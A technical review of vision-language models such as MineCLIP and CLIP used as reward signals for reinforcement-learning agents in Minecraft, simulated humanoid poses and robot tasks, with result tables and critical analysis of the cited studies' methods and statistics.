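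MineCLIP takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, at 160 by 256 pixels. CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-B/16 transformer, turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers. *MineDojo* tested two aggregators for combining the 16 vectors into one. The first averages them, so a clip played backwards gets the same embedding as the original. The second is a transformer with two attention layers, which can use the order of the frames. The combined vector then passes through two small adapter layers that initially leave it almost unchanged. CLIP's text encoder embeds the passage, and training uses a contrastive loss like CLIP's.

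Training changed only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder and the newly added parts. It made two passes over the data with 64 pairs on each of eight GPUs, which comes to about 2,500 updates if each update used all eight.

### The training loop

At the start of each episode, the agent receives a goal such as "milk a cow". At each step it sees the current frame, its position and direction, and the blocks immediately around it. It chooses one of 89 actions: 81 camera turns, six movements, "use" and "attack". MineCLIP scores the last 16 frames against the goal, and PPO updates the policy. The reward is DIRECT for tasks involving animals and monsters and DELTA for creative tasks.

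Klissarov and colleagues point out that such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that the current state doesn't determine it. Two identical views can earn different rewards depending on what the agent saw before. The policy receives no information about earlier steps except its last action, so it may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

MineCLIP has 150 million parameters, and running all of it at every step would be slow. As in the basic CLIP loop, the program embeds the goal only once. The policy uses MineCLIP's frozen image encoder to process its visual input, so the program encodes each frame once for both the policy and the reward. Consecutive 16-frame windows share 15 frames, so the program stores their vectors and encodes only the new frame. Only the small aggregator has to process the whole window again.

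The agent's footage also has to resemble YouTube videos. An untrained agent can swing the camera by up to 60 degrees per step, and *MineDojo* found that the reward became much less reliable on such jerky video. An extra loss therefore discourages abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities. The agent's clips probably still cover much less time than the training clips. The 16 frames of a training clip cover 8 to 16 seconds, but Minecraft runs at 20 updates per second, so 16 consecutive frames from the agent cover less than one second if each step is one update.

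The last part of the method is self-imitation. The program saves episodes that succeeded or whose total reward was well above average. Every 100,000 steps, it trains the policy to repeat the actions in them, so a rare success can influence learning many times. *MineDojo* reports that this greatly improved performance and stability.

### Results on twelve tasks

*MineDojo* trained one agent for each of three groups of four tasks. The agents started with the tools they needed, such as a bucket or a sword, and the animal tasks started with animals nearby. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. "Manual" is a hand-written dense reward, and "success only" is a single reward for finishing the task.

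| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, average | Manual | Success only | Unmodified CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
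| Combat zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Combat pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Combat enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

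MineCLIP's clearest success is in hunting a cow, where its reward led to an 83.5% success rate, compared with 48.3% for the manual reward. The manual reward did worse even though it rewarded the agent for approaching the cow and for each hit, using exact distances that MineCLIP did not have. With sheep the manual reward was far better, and no reward taught the agent to defeat an enderman, a monster from another part of the game's world.

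Unmodified CLIP scored zero on all eight programmatic tasks. *MineDojo* suggests that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP's scores mislead the agent and are worse than no guidance. The spider task fits this explanation, since agents trained with only the success reward reached 47.8% there. But the comparison is fair only if the CLIP agents also received the success reward, and *MineDojo* mentions that reward only for the MineCLIP agents.

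The attention aggregator did much better than averaging on the animal tasks, but averaging did better on the zombie and portal tasks. Some of these differences may be due to chance. One training run with 98% success and two with about 1% would produce a result like the 33.4 ± 45.6 for finding an ocean. The 600 test episodes behind each figure measure three trained agents precisely, but they are little help in predicting how a fourth would perform.

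### The comparison with hand-written rewards

*MineDojo* describes MineCLIP as competitive with manual rewards. On the programmatic tasks, however, the MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success, so these results don't show how well the similarity reward works alone. The "success only" column, for agents trained without the similarity reward, gives an idea of how much that reward added. These agents almost never succeeded on the animal tasks, so MineCLIP's contribution there was essential. Against spiders, they succeeded in nearly half of the episodes.

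The paper also says that MineCLIP outperformed the manual reward on three tasks. The attention version did so on only two, and on one of them, milking, it led by just 1.7 points, with a spread of about 40 points between runs. The third task must be fighting zombies, where the averaging version won.

*MineDojo* concludes that the two rewards are comparable, mainly because a paired t-test over the eight programmatic tasks gave a p-value of 0.40. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with no difference. With eight tasks, they are also compatible with large differences, so the test doesn't show that the rewards are comparable. In the published averages, the attention version is 7.4 percentage points behind the manual reward (95% confidence interval from 27 points behind to 12 points ahead).

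MineCLIP made several tasks learnable without anyone writing a dense reward for them. This is useful even if a hand-written reward works better, because someone has to write that reward separately for each task.

### MineCLIP as its own judge

The success rates on the four creative tasks come from the attention version of MineCLIP, which evaluated every agent, including those trained with its rewards. To check these evaluations, people assembled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. MineCLIP then classified each episode as a success or failure by comparing its average score over the episode with a threshold.

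*MineDojo* measured agreement with the human labels by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted successes that are real with the share of real successes that are detected. The attention version scored between 97.4 and 100 out of 100 on the four tasks. Unmodified CLIP scored 98.4 for oceans and 80.6 for holes. It scored 48.7 for portals and 54.1 for carpets, both below the 66.7 that labeling every episode a success would have scored.

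This is good evidence that MineCLIP can distinguish success from failure in ordinary episodes of these tasks. It is weaker evidence about agents trained to raise MineCLIP's score, because such an agent may find views that MineCLIP scores too highly and that don't appear among the 200 episodes. To rule this out, people would have to label episodes from the trained agents. Until then, the 97.6% for laying carpet means that MineCLIP classified 97.6% of the episodes as successful.

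The ocean task also shows that a model can recognise success accurately and still provide a poor reward for training. CLIP recognised finished ocean episodes almost perfectly, but agents trained on its reward found an ocean only 9.9% of the time. Recognising success only requires telling an ocean from a meadow, whereas a useful reward must also help an agent in the meadow decide which way to walk.

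MineCLIP was less reliable on more complex activities. *MineDojo* tested it on five further tasks, using 50 YouTube clips for each task and a set of negative examples. The attention version's F1 score was 95.9 for riding a minecart and 91.4 for building a fence, but 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. If there were as many negative examples as positive ones, labeling every clip as positive would have scored higher for houses.

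### New scenery and new tasks

*MineDojo* also tested trained agents in unfamiliar terrain, weather and light. Their success rate hardly changed for milking a cow (64.5% to 64.8%), but it fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting a cow and from 80.5% to 62.1% for fighting spiders. The same comparison includes CLIP agents that milked cows 90.0% of the time in familiar scenery and 29.2% in new scenery. These agents learned by imitation and used CLIP only to process what they saw, so their results don't contradict the zeros above. The comparison is therefore about vision, and it doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training method.

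In another experiment, a single agent learned all twelve tasks by imitating successful episodes from the earlier training. It sheared sheep 73.5% of the time, up from 12.1%, and hunted them 27.0% of the time, up from 8.1%, but its success rate at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 46.8%. The earlier agents had evidently produced enough successes with sheep to learn from, so their poor results on those tasks were probably not all due to MineCLIP's scores.

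The twelve-task agent hunted a pig in only 1.3% of episodes and collected spider string in 1.6% before it had trained on either goal. After further training with the MineCLIP reward, using about 5% of the original number of samples, it reached 46.0% and 36.5%. New agents trained with the same reward and number of samples reached 0.0% and 12.5%. The reward worked for new sentences without any change to MineCLIP, but the agent needed further training, which was much more effective because it had already trained on similar tasks.

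### Longer tasks

All twelve tasks are short, and the agent starts with the right tool. Making a stone pickaxe from nothing requires collecting logs, making planks and sticks, building a crafting table, making a wooden pickaxe, mining stone, and then crafting the stone pickaxe. Later agents used a language model for planning and kept the MineCLIP reward for individual steps.

In DECKARD, by Nottingham and colleagues, a language model predicts which items are needed to make which others. The agent learns a separate policy for each item it has to collect, starting from VPT, a model already trained to imitate videos of human play. Each policy is rewarded for obtaining its item, with a small bonus based on MineCLIP's score. Crafting takes a single action and needs no training. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, while a version without the language model's predictions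 took 32 million.

This tells us little about MineCLIP, because both versions used it and Nottingham and colleagues did not test DECKARD without it. A more informative comparison is with an agent that had the same starting model and the MineCLIP bonus but did not divide tasks into subgoals. That agent failed completely on the items that need the most steps. The bonus measures how much the last few seconds look like "craft a stone pickaxe", so it gives little help to an agent that first has to find a tree.

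Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they used PPO with the MineCLIP reward as a baseline for RL-GPT. The baseline never succeeded on any of the six long tasks for which they report results. One of these was milking a cow, but here the agent first had to make the bucket. With hand-coded crafting actions, the baseline succeeded at milking 46% of the time. Across all ten tasks, its success rate with these actions was 33% to 50% on four and at most 3% on the other six.

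RL-GPT, in which GPT-4 writes code for the parts of a task that are easy to program, succeeded 32% to 85% of the time on the same ten tasks. It kept a MineCLIP reward but added a reward for getting closer to the target, measured with the simulator's distance sensor. Most of the improvement probably came from new actions, such as "attack 20 times", which breaks a block without the policy having to choose "attack" at every step. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, the success rate was 58.5% when the language model designed the actions and 41.8% when it designed the reward.

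### Looking ahead with MineCLIP

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found another use for MineCLIP in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*. Their agent, LS-Imagine, learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises on imagined sequences. These sequences are typically about 15 steps long, too short to reach a distant tree, so LS-Imagine can jump ahead to an imagined state in which it has already arrived.

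To decide where to jump, the program takes a single frame and makes 16 increasingly close crops of each of about 80 regions. Each sequence of crops resembles a video of walking towards that region, and MineCLIP scores it against the goal, such as "cut a tree". The scores form a map of the most promising parts of the view. Each map requires about 1,300 crops, so a smaller network learns to predict the map directly.

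The agent's reward has three parts: the success reward, the ordinary MineCLIP score of recent frames, and a bonus for having promising regions near the centre of the view. After one million steps, LS-Imagine did better than DreamerV3, the world-model method on which it builds:

| Task | LS-Imagine | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a log | 80.6% | 53.3% |
| Collect water | 77.3% | 55.7% |
| Collect sand | 62.7% | 59.9% |
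| Shear a sheep | 54.3% | 25.1% |
| Mine iron ore | 20.3% | 16.8% |

Li and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed the long jumps, and that the map bonus mattered mainly early in training. They did not test the method without the ordinary MineCLIP score, so its contribution is unknown. The zooming also treats getting closer to an object as progress, which works for trees and sheep but not for tasks such as building a house. Li and colleagues say the method doesn't suit fixed cameras or goals more complex than approaching an object.

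### Replacing the similarity reward

Two later methods do not use similarity as the reward. In one of them, *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) translate a text or video into a goal state inside a world model and reward the agent based on how many steps away that state appears to be. They observed that agents often exploited a reward based on cosine similarity to the goal state, particularly in movement tasks. On a set of simulated walking and kitchen tasks, their method scored 0.81 on average, against 0.52 without the distance reward. The cosine similarity they tested compares two states of the world model, so these results are only indirect evidence about MineCLIP.

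Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested MineCLIP directly. Their own method shows pairs of images to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that generates text, and asks which is closer to the goal. Its answers train two small reward networks, one that scores single images and one that judges whether the agent has made progress. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Reward | Combat spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
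|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | 99 | 38 | 67 | 58 |
| Success only | 84 | 37 | 47 | 15 |
| Unmodified CLIP | 59 | 37 | 40 | 2 |
| MineCLIP | 11 | 31 | 20 | 9 |
| VLM-AR3L | 85 | 95 | 70 | 52 |

MineCLIP did worse than the success reward on all four tasks and worse than unmodified CLIP on three. The set-up differed in important ways from that of *MineDojo*, whose results seem to point the other way. Chen and colleagues left out self-imitation, gave their MineCLIP agents no success reward, and used MineCLIP's raw output as the reward without subtracting the level expected by chance. In *MineDojo*'s tests, leaving out just that subtraction cut success at hunting a cow from 83.5% to zero. The new figures are also rough, since each comes from three training runs with five test episodes apiece. The test shows that MineCLIP's raw score is a poor reward by itself, but it doesn't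 overturn the results of *MineDojo*'s full method.

Chen and colleagues also tested the scores without training an agent. For each task, they made 100 pairs of images and measured how often each model correctly judged whether the second was closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right 39% to 56% of the time, which is about chance, while Gemini was right 76% to 82% of the time. Single images put MineCLIP at a disadvantage because it was trained on 16-frame sequences. Still, an agent learns from small differences between one moment and the next, and this result suggests that MineCLIP often misjudges them.

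### MineCLIP as a pair of eyes

By 2026, researchers used MineCLIP mainly as a supplementary reward or a baseline for new methods, but they still used its encoder to process Minecraft images. The Minecraft agents in VLM-AR3L process their visual observations with MineCLIP's frozen image encoder. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) extracts features from game frames with the encoder from CLIP4MC, a later variant of MineCLIP. The instruction-following agent STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP embeddings as goals.

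MineCLIP doesn't transfer well to other games, even similar ones. *CrafterDojo* (2025) tested it on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Given a video and 61 possible captions, MineCLIP ranked the right caption in its top ten 28% of the time. Random guessing would score 16%, and an encoder trained on Crafter scored 96%.

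## Humanoid poses and the size of the encoder

Many of the Minecraft agents received a reward for success as well as MineCLIP's score, which makes it hard to tell how much the similarity contributed. Rocamonde and colleagues instead trained a simulated humanoid with the score from an unmodified CLIP as its only reward. They chose eight poses and wrote one sentence for each. The humanoid learned five of the poses, partly learned a sixth, and failed at the other two. In a further test on kneeling, only the largest of four encoders worked.

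### Eight poses from eight sentences

The robot is the standard humanoid of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. An episode lasts 100 steps and a training run 10 million. The learning algorithm is SAC, with settings chosen in preliminary runs on kneeling and then kept for every pose. The reward is the plain cosine similarity, without goal-baseline regularization, and the encoder is ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model available to the public at the time. Every prompt begins with "a humanoid robot" and is the first wording that Rocamonde and colleagues tried:

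| Pose | Rest of the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |
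| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

Each success rate describes a single policy. Rocamonde and colleagues saved the policy every 128,000 steps in each of four training runs per pose, and picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes of that policy and recorded whether the robot held the pose for about 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot was in the pose for at least half of it. The criteria were fairly strict. For the lotus position, for example, both knees had to be on the floor and facing outwards, with the feet facing inwards. Hands that only touched did not count as crossed arms.

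Four runs with about 78 saved policies each make roughly 300 candidates, so a rate of 100% means that the best candidate was reliable. We can't tell from this rate how many of the four runs succeeded. The selection is fair because it used only CLIP's score, which is available for any task. The rating is weaker evidence because the only rater was an author who knew what the robot was supposed to do. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased, and they published videos of the agents so that others could judge.

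Rocamonde and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible in the simulator. If so, an agent would fail even with a good hand-written reward in place of CLIP. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish such similar poses. The 64% success rate for hands on hips suggests that it sometimes can. Rewriting the prompts and tuning the algorithm brought no major improvement on any of the three poses. Goal-baseline regularization made little difference at a strength of 0.2 and made the results worse at 0.4 and 0.6.

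### Repainting the robot

Before training, Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and background in the standard simulation more realistic colours. They also replaced the camera that follows the robot with a fixed one that looks slightly down on it. For kneeling, they also trained agents in the original simulation and with the new colours alone. The success rates were 36% and 91%, compared with 100% for agents trained with both changes. They did not test the new camera with the old colours.

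The robot's body and the physics were the same in all three cases, so the gain came entirely from changes to the image that CLIP scored. These changes probably helped because CLIP learned from internet images, few of which look like the simulator's default graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues saw the same effect in a much simpler task, where a car learned to climb a hill only after they added realistic textures.

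### Comparing rewards without training

Besides watching videos, Rocamonde and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between CLIP's reward and human labels. Adam Gleave and colleagues, who proposed this distance in 2021, start by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If R includes potential-based shaping, the added terms cancel the shaping, apart from a constant. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the standardised rewards, so shaping, offset and scale don't affect it.

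CLIP's reward depends only on the state that the agent reaches. The two terms with γ then cancel, and the standard form is just the reward minus its average, so one can correlate the raw scores. If a share p of the frames show the goal, the correlation with human labels of 1 and 0 is

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (average score of goal frames − average score of other frames) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose half the frames show kneeling, their average score is 0.28, the average of the others is 0.26, and σ is 0.0125. The correlation is 0.8 and the distance 0.32. If only one frame in ten shows kneeling but the scores within each group stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.62 and the distance rises to 0.43. EPIC distances are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of frames.

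For kneeling, one author labelled frames from policies saved during the best training run with the largest encoder, ViT-bigG-14. These frames may make the smaller encoders look more accurate than they are. If ViT-H-14 scores some odd crouch too highly, an agent trained on its reward will find that crouch and stay in it. But if the agent trained with ViT-bigG-14 never crouched that way, the error doesn't affect ViT-H-14's EPIC distance.

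### Four encoders and one pose

Rocamonde and colleagues trained humanoids to kneel, using four different encoders to compute the reward. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The others, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, come from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on a public collection of images. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller encoders and 100% with ViT-bigG-14. The EPIC distance, by contrast, fell steadily from one encoder to the next, almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the encoder's size.

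A steady improvement in the reward can produce a sudden change in behaviour because the EPIC distance reflects all the frames, while an agent looks for the frames with the highest score. Suppose that a third of the frames show the robot standing, a third crouching and a third kneeling, and that four invented encoders all give standing 0.25 and crouching 0.28. They differ only in their score for kneeling:

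| Encoder | Score for kneeling | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.270 | 0.64 | Crouching |
| B | 0.275 | 0.57 | Crouching |
| C | 0.285 | 0.44 | Kneeling |
| D | 0.290 | 0.39 | Kneeling |

The distance shrinks gradually from A to D, but the best policy switches from crouching to kneeling between B and C. An agent that learns perfectly would have a success rate of 0% with A and B and 100% with C and D. The success criterion makes the jump even sharper, because a robot that kneels for a quarter of every episode still scores 0%.

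The size study is weak evidence for a threshold at any particular size, because it covers only one pose, with two training runs per encoder. If ViT-bigG-14 and ViT-H-14 were equally good and two of their four runs succeeded by luck, both successes would belong to ViT-bigG-14 one time in six. Rocamonde and colleagues also used the same SAC settings for every encoder, and a smaller encoder might have worked with different settings. They write that only the largest model could also teach the robot to raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but they report the comparison only for kneeling. The general trend that larger encoders give better rewards is more believable than the threshold, since the EPIC distances support it and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports the same trend.

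Goal-baseline regularization reduced the EPIC distance for all four encoders, and most for the small ones. This makes sense if a small encoder's scores depend more on details unrelated to the pose. For kneeling, the only evidence that regularization helps is the EPIC distance. The largest encoder already reached 100% success without it, so there was no room for improvement, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an agent trained with a small encoder would learn to kneel.

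### The same reward on another humanoid

In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) tested the CLIP reward again as a baseline for their own method, TADPoLe. They kept ViT-bigG-14 but changed nearly everything else. Their humanoid came from a different collection of simulated tasks, and their prompts were shorter ("a person kneeling"). They trained for 2 million steps with TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of the world, and evaluated the last policy instead of the best one.

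For each pose, 25 paid participants watched one video and said whether it matched the prompt. The table gives the share who said yes:

| Prompt | CLIP reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|
| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 64% |
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 84% |
| "a dog standing" | 16% | 84% |

Luo and colleagues count a pose as learned if a majority accepted the video. By this rule the CLIP agent learned the lotus position, with 13 votes out of 25, but not kneeling, with 12. Each figure counts votes on a single video, so neither is comparable with the success rates of Rocamonde and colleagues. The votes do suggest that the CLIP reward can produce recognisable poses in a new setting, though without the near-perfect results of the original. The agent did well at standing, earning 247 points on the simulator's own measure, against 288 for an agent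 trained on that measure.

TADPoLe replaces the encoder with a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds noise to the current frame and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The main part of the reward is the squared difference between the two predictions, which should be largest when the noisy frame already contains something that fits the prompt. A smaller part rewards frames for which the prompt makes the prediction more accurate, which should favour natural-looking poses. TADPoLe got more votes than CLIP on all four prompts, but with 25 voters and one video each, only the gap for the dog is convincingly large.

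### Starting from human movement

A humanoid trained from scratch can twist itself into any position that scores well. *AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) limits this by first training a low-level controller to imitate 93 recordings of human movement, such as walking, dancing and kicking. A second policy chooses among the learned movements six times a second, and its reward is the CLIP similarity plus a bonus for staying close to the recordings. If the similarity falls eight times in a row, the program usually restarts the episode.

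AnySkill uses ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the ViT-L-14 that failed to teach kneeling. Cui and colleagues had 24 online workers rate its results for five descriptions on a scale from 0 to 10. Its average rating for success was 6.2, compared with 4.3 and 3.2 for two earlier methods that also generate motion with CLIP. The tasks differ from kneeling, so this doesn't refute the size study, but it suggests that the encoder size an agent needs depends on how many bad solutions the agent can reach. If the controller produces only human-like movements, the encoder doesn't have to distinguish a kneeling person from a contorted body on the floor.

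Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite vague instructions as descriptions of posture, so that "kick" became "left leg forward, right leg retreats". Without this step, the success rating fell from 6.2 to 3.1. The rating also fell from 6.2 to 3.2 when they replaced the plain cosine with the regularized reward of Rocamonde and colleagues. This seems to contradict the finding that regularization helps small encoders most. However, Cui and colleagues describe that reward as adjusting the text embedding, whereas the original adjusts the image embedding, so they may have tested something different.

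AnySkill did worse on instructions that take time to carry out. Told to "walk in a circle", the robot might not complete the circle, because it is hard to tell from a single image which way to go next. Its successor, *GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adds rules written by a language model. These set precise physical requirements for the task, while the image-text model judges whether the movement looks right and natural. A small network computes CLIP-style features directly from the robot's pose, so the program doesn't have to render images. *GROVE* reports 25.7% better task completion and 8.4 times faster training than earlier methods.

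Text2Control, by Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), uses the image-text model only to choose a goal that matches the text. A policy already trained to reach given goals then moves the humanoid to that goal. People can check the chosen goal before the humanoid moves, which isn't possible if the goal emerges only during training.

### Rewarding motion

No single frame shows whether a robot is walking, so an agent rewarded for looking like "a person walking" can take up the most walk-like pose and freeze. Video encoders should help because they score several frames together. Luo, He and colleagues tested the video encoder ViCLIP on windows of eight frames. Their humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture and earned 26 ± 40 points on the simulator's measure of walking. A version of TADPoLe based on a video generator earned 146 ± 48, and an agent trained on the measure itself earned 275.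 A simulated dog trained with ViCLIP's reward moved into one pose and stayed there.

*Multi-View Video Reward Shaping* (MVR; Luo, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) combines a video encoder with several cameras and a hand-written task reward. During training, the program renders one episode in nine as a video from one of four directions, chosen at random, and ViCLIP scores 64-frame segments of the video against the prompt. A small network then learns to assign a relevance f(s) to each state of the robot's body, so the program doesn't have to render every step.

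The network doesn't copy ViCLIP's scores, because they depend on the camera and on visual details that joint angles cannot explain. Instead, it learns from pairs of segments. If ViCLIP scores two videos ψ and ψ′, the probability that the first fits the prompt better is taken to be

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ψ − ψ′)))

The network computes the same kind of probability from the average relevance of the states in each segment, and training reduces the difference between the two probabilities. A second training term makes the network's representations of two segments about as similar as ViCLIP's embeddings of the two videos. This is meant to average out differences between cameras.

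The program also keeps the ten segments with the highest video scores as a reference set. The agent's reward is

r(s) = task reward + w × average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

Here s′ runs over the states in the reference set, σ is the logistic function used in the formula for P, and w is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, whichever works best for the task. The visual term increases with the relevance of the current state compared with the agent's own best attempts.

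Luo, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for adding a similarity score to the task reward, which can change the best policy. They argue that their visual term avoids lasting conflict because it approaches zero once the agent matches the reference set. But when f(s) equals f(s′), the term is log ½, or about −0.69. A constant of −0.69 would be harmless in episodes of fixed length, but at that point the agent can still increase its reward by raising its relevance further, though the incentive is weaker than in a poor state. MVR's reward is also a weighted sum, and because the visual term isn't potential-based, the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same.

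### MVR's results

The main test uses nine tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks with hand-written rewards. All the methods in the table use the algorithm TQC, a relative of SAC, and all receive the task reward. The figures are average returns over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Task | MVR | Task reward only | With CLIP | With RoboCLIP | Counts as success |
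|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 927 ± 2 | 511 ± 299 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 700 |
| Run | 749 ± 57 | 648 ± 187 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 700 |
| Climb stairs | 209 ± 166 | 283 ± 121 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 700 |
| Cross slopes | 735 ± 143 | 515 ± 106 | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 700 |
| Stand | 919 ± 29 | 577 ± 371 | 729 ± 102 | 850 ± 109 | 800 |
| Sit, chair close behind | 861 ± 19 | 822 ± 101 | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 750 |
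| Sit, movable chair | 757 ± 109 | 512 ± 155 | 323 ± 46 | 559 ± 192 | 750 |
| Balance, fixed pivot | 300 ± 58 | 257 ± 54 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 800 |
| Balance, moving pivot | 96 ± 11 | 92 ± 11 | 107 ± 25 | 97 ± 18 | 800 |

MVR passed the success threshold on six tasks, while the task reward alone passed it on one. Adding CLIP's image score cut the return on running from 648 to 15, as one would expect if the agent held the pose that looked most like running. On the two balancing tasks, where the right behaviour is roughly a fixed pose, CLIP had the highest average. MVR did slightly worse than the task reward alone on stairs, perhaps because its prompt for stairs and slopes was just "a humanoid robot walking".

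The CLIP column is not a fair test of Rocamonde and colleagues' method. It uses ViT-H-14, which failed to teach kneeling in their study, instead of ViT-bigG-14. It also replaces CLIP's score for each frame with the prediction of a network trained on a sample of frames, because scoring every step would have been too slow. The drop in running is so large that a better encoder probably wouldn't reverse it, but ViT-bigG-14 might have done much better on other tasks, such as sitting.

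With three runs per task, the averages can also vary a lot by chance. In another comparison in *MVR*, the same method averages 581 for running instead of 749, and 622 for slopes instead of 735. Both lower averages are below the success threshold, and 581 is also below the 648 achieved with the task reward alone. MVR's advantage is most reliable for walking and standing, where the results hardly differ between the two comparisons.

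The benefit of several cameras depends on the task. For sitting on a movable chair, cameras at the robot's sides did better than those in front and behind, probably because they show the distance to the chair. Random switching among the four cameras averaged 757, compared with 724 for the best single camera. For running, the best single camera scored 875 and switching scored 749. Switching is still useful if nobody knows in advance which camera is best. MVR's clearest gain over the task reward alone came in a tenth task, in which the humanoid walks through closely spaced poles that hide parts of its body. MVR scored 956 and the task reward alone scored 602, though this test did not compare MVR with a single camera.

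Encoder size mattered less than it did for kneeling. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared ViCLIP models with 428 million and 150 million parameters on four tasks. The larger model did better at running (749 against 517) and at sitting on a movable chair (757 against 690). The smaller one did better on slopes (779 against 735), and the two were equal at standing. The smaller model's result for running varied by 383 points between runs, so even the largest gap may be due to chance. The task reward probably makes MVR less dependent on its encoder, since the agent gets useful guidance even where the visual score is wrong.

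MVR was also slightly ahead on ten robot-arm tasks, with an average success rate of 54%, compared with 51% for RoboCLIP, 47% for CLIP and 44% for the task reward alone. A variant with only a success signal and the visual term reached 51%. Luo, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the visual term can make up for a missing dense reward, but they don't report how well the success signal works by itself.

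For the humanoid, MVR's visual term could not replace the task reward. Without the task reward, returns were 8 for standing, 2 for running, 1 for slopes and 3 for sitting on a movable chair. Rocamonde and colleagues had taught a humanoid to stand using similarity as the only reward, so the failure isn't inherent in such rewards. MVR's visual term is always negative, which may partly explain the failure. If a fall ends the episode, an agent that receives only this term does best by falling immediately.

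## Simple control, robot arms and household tasks with pretrained encoders

In household and robot-arm tasks, the goal often concerns one small object in a scene that otherwise hardly changes. Researchers have tested pretrained encoders on such tasks without further training, and also on two simple control tasks, one with a pole and one with a car. The encoders' image-text similarity scores were good enough to teach an agent to balance the pole or open a phone app, but they were worse than chance at recognising a turned stove knob from a text description.

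### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues tried CLIP on CartPole and MountainCar before moving on to the humanoid. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The prompt for this task was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must gather speed by rocking back and forth. The prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

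Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's reward against the angle of the pole and the horizontal position of the car. The reward for the pole peaked when it was vertical, and goal-baseline regularization made little difference. The standard MountainCar is a plain drawing, and its reward was highest at roughly the right place but rose towards it very unevenly. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and also used regularization, the curve became much smoother. With strong regularization, it resembled the slope of the hill.

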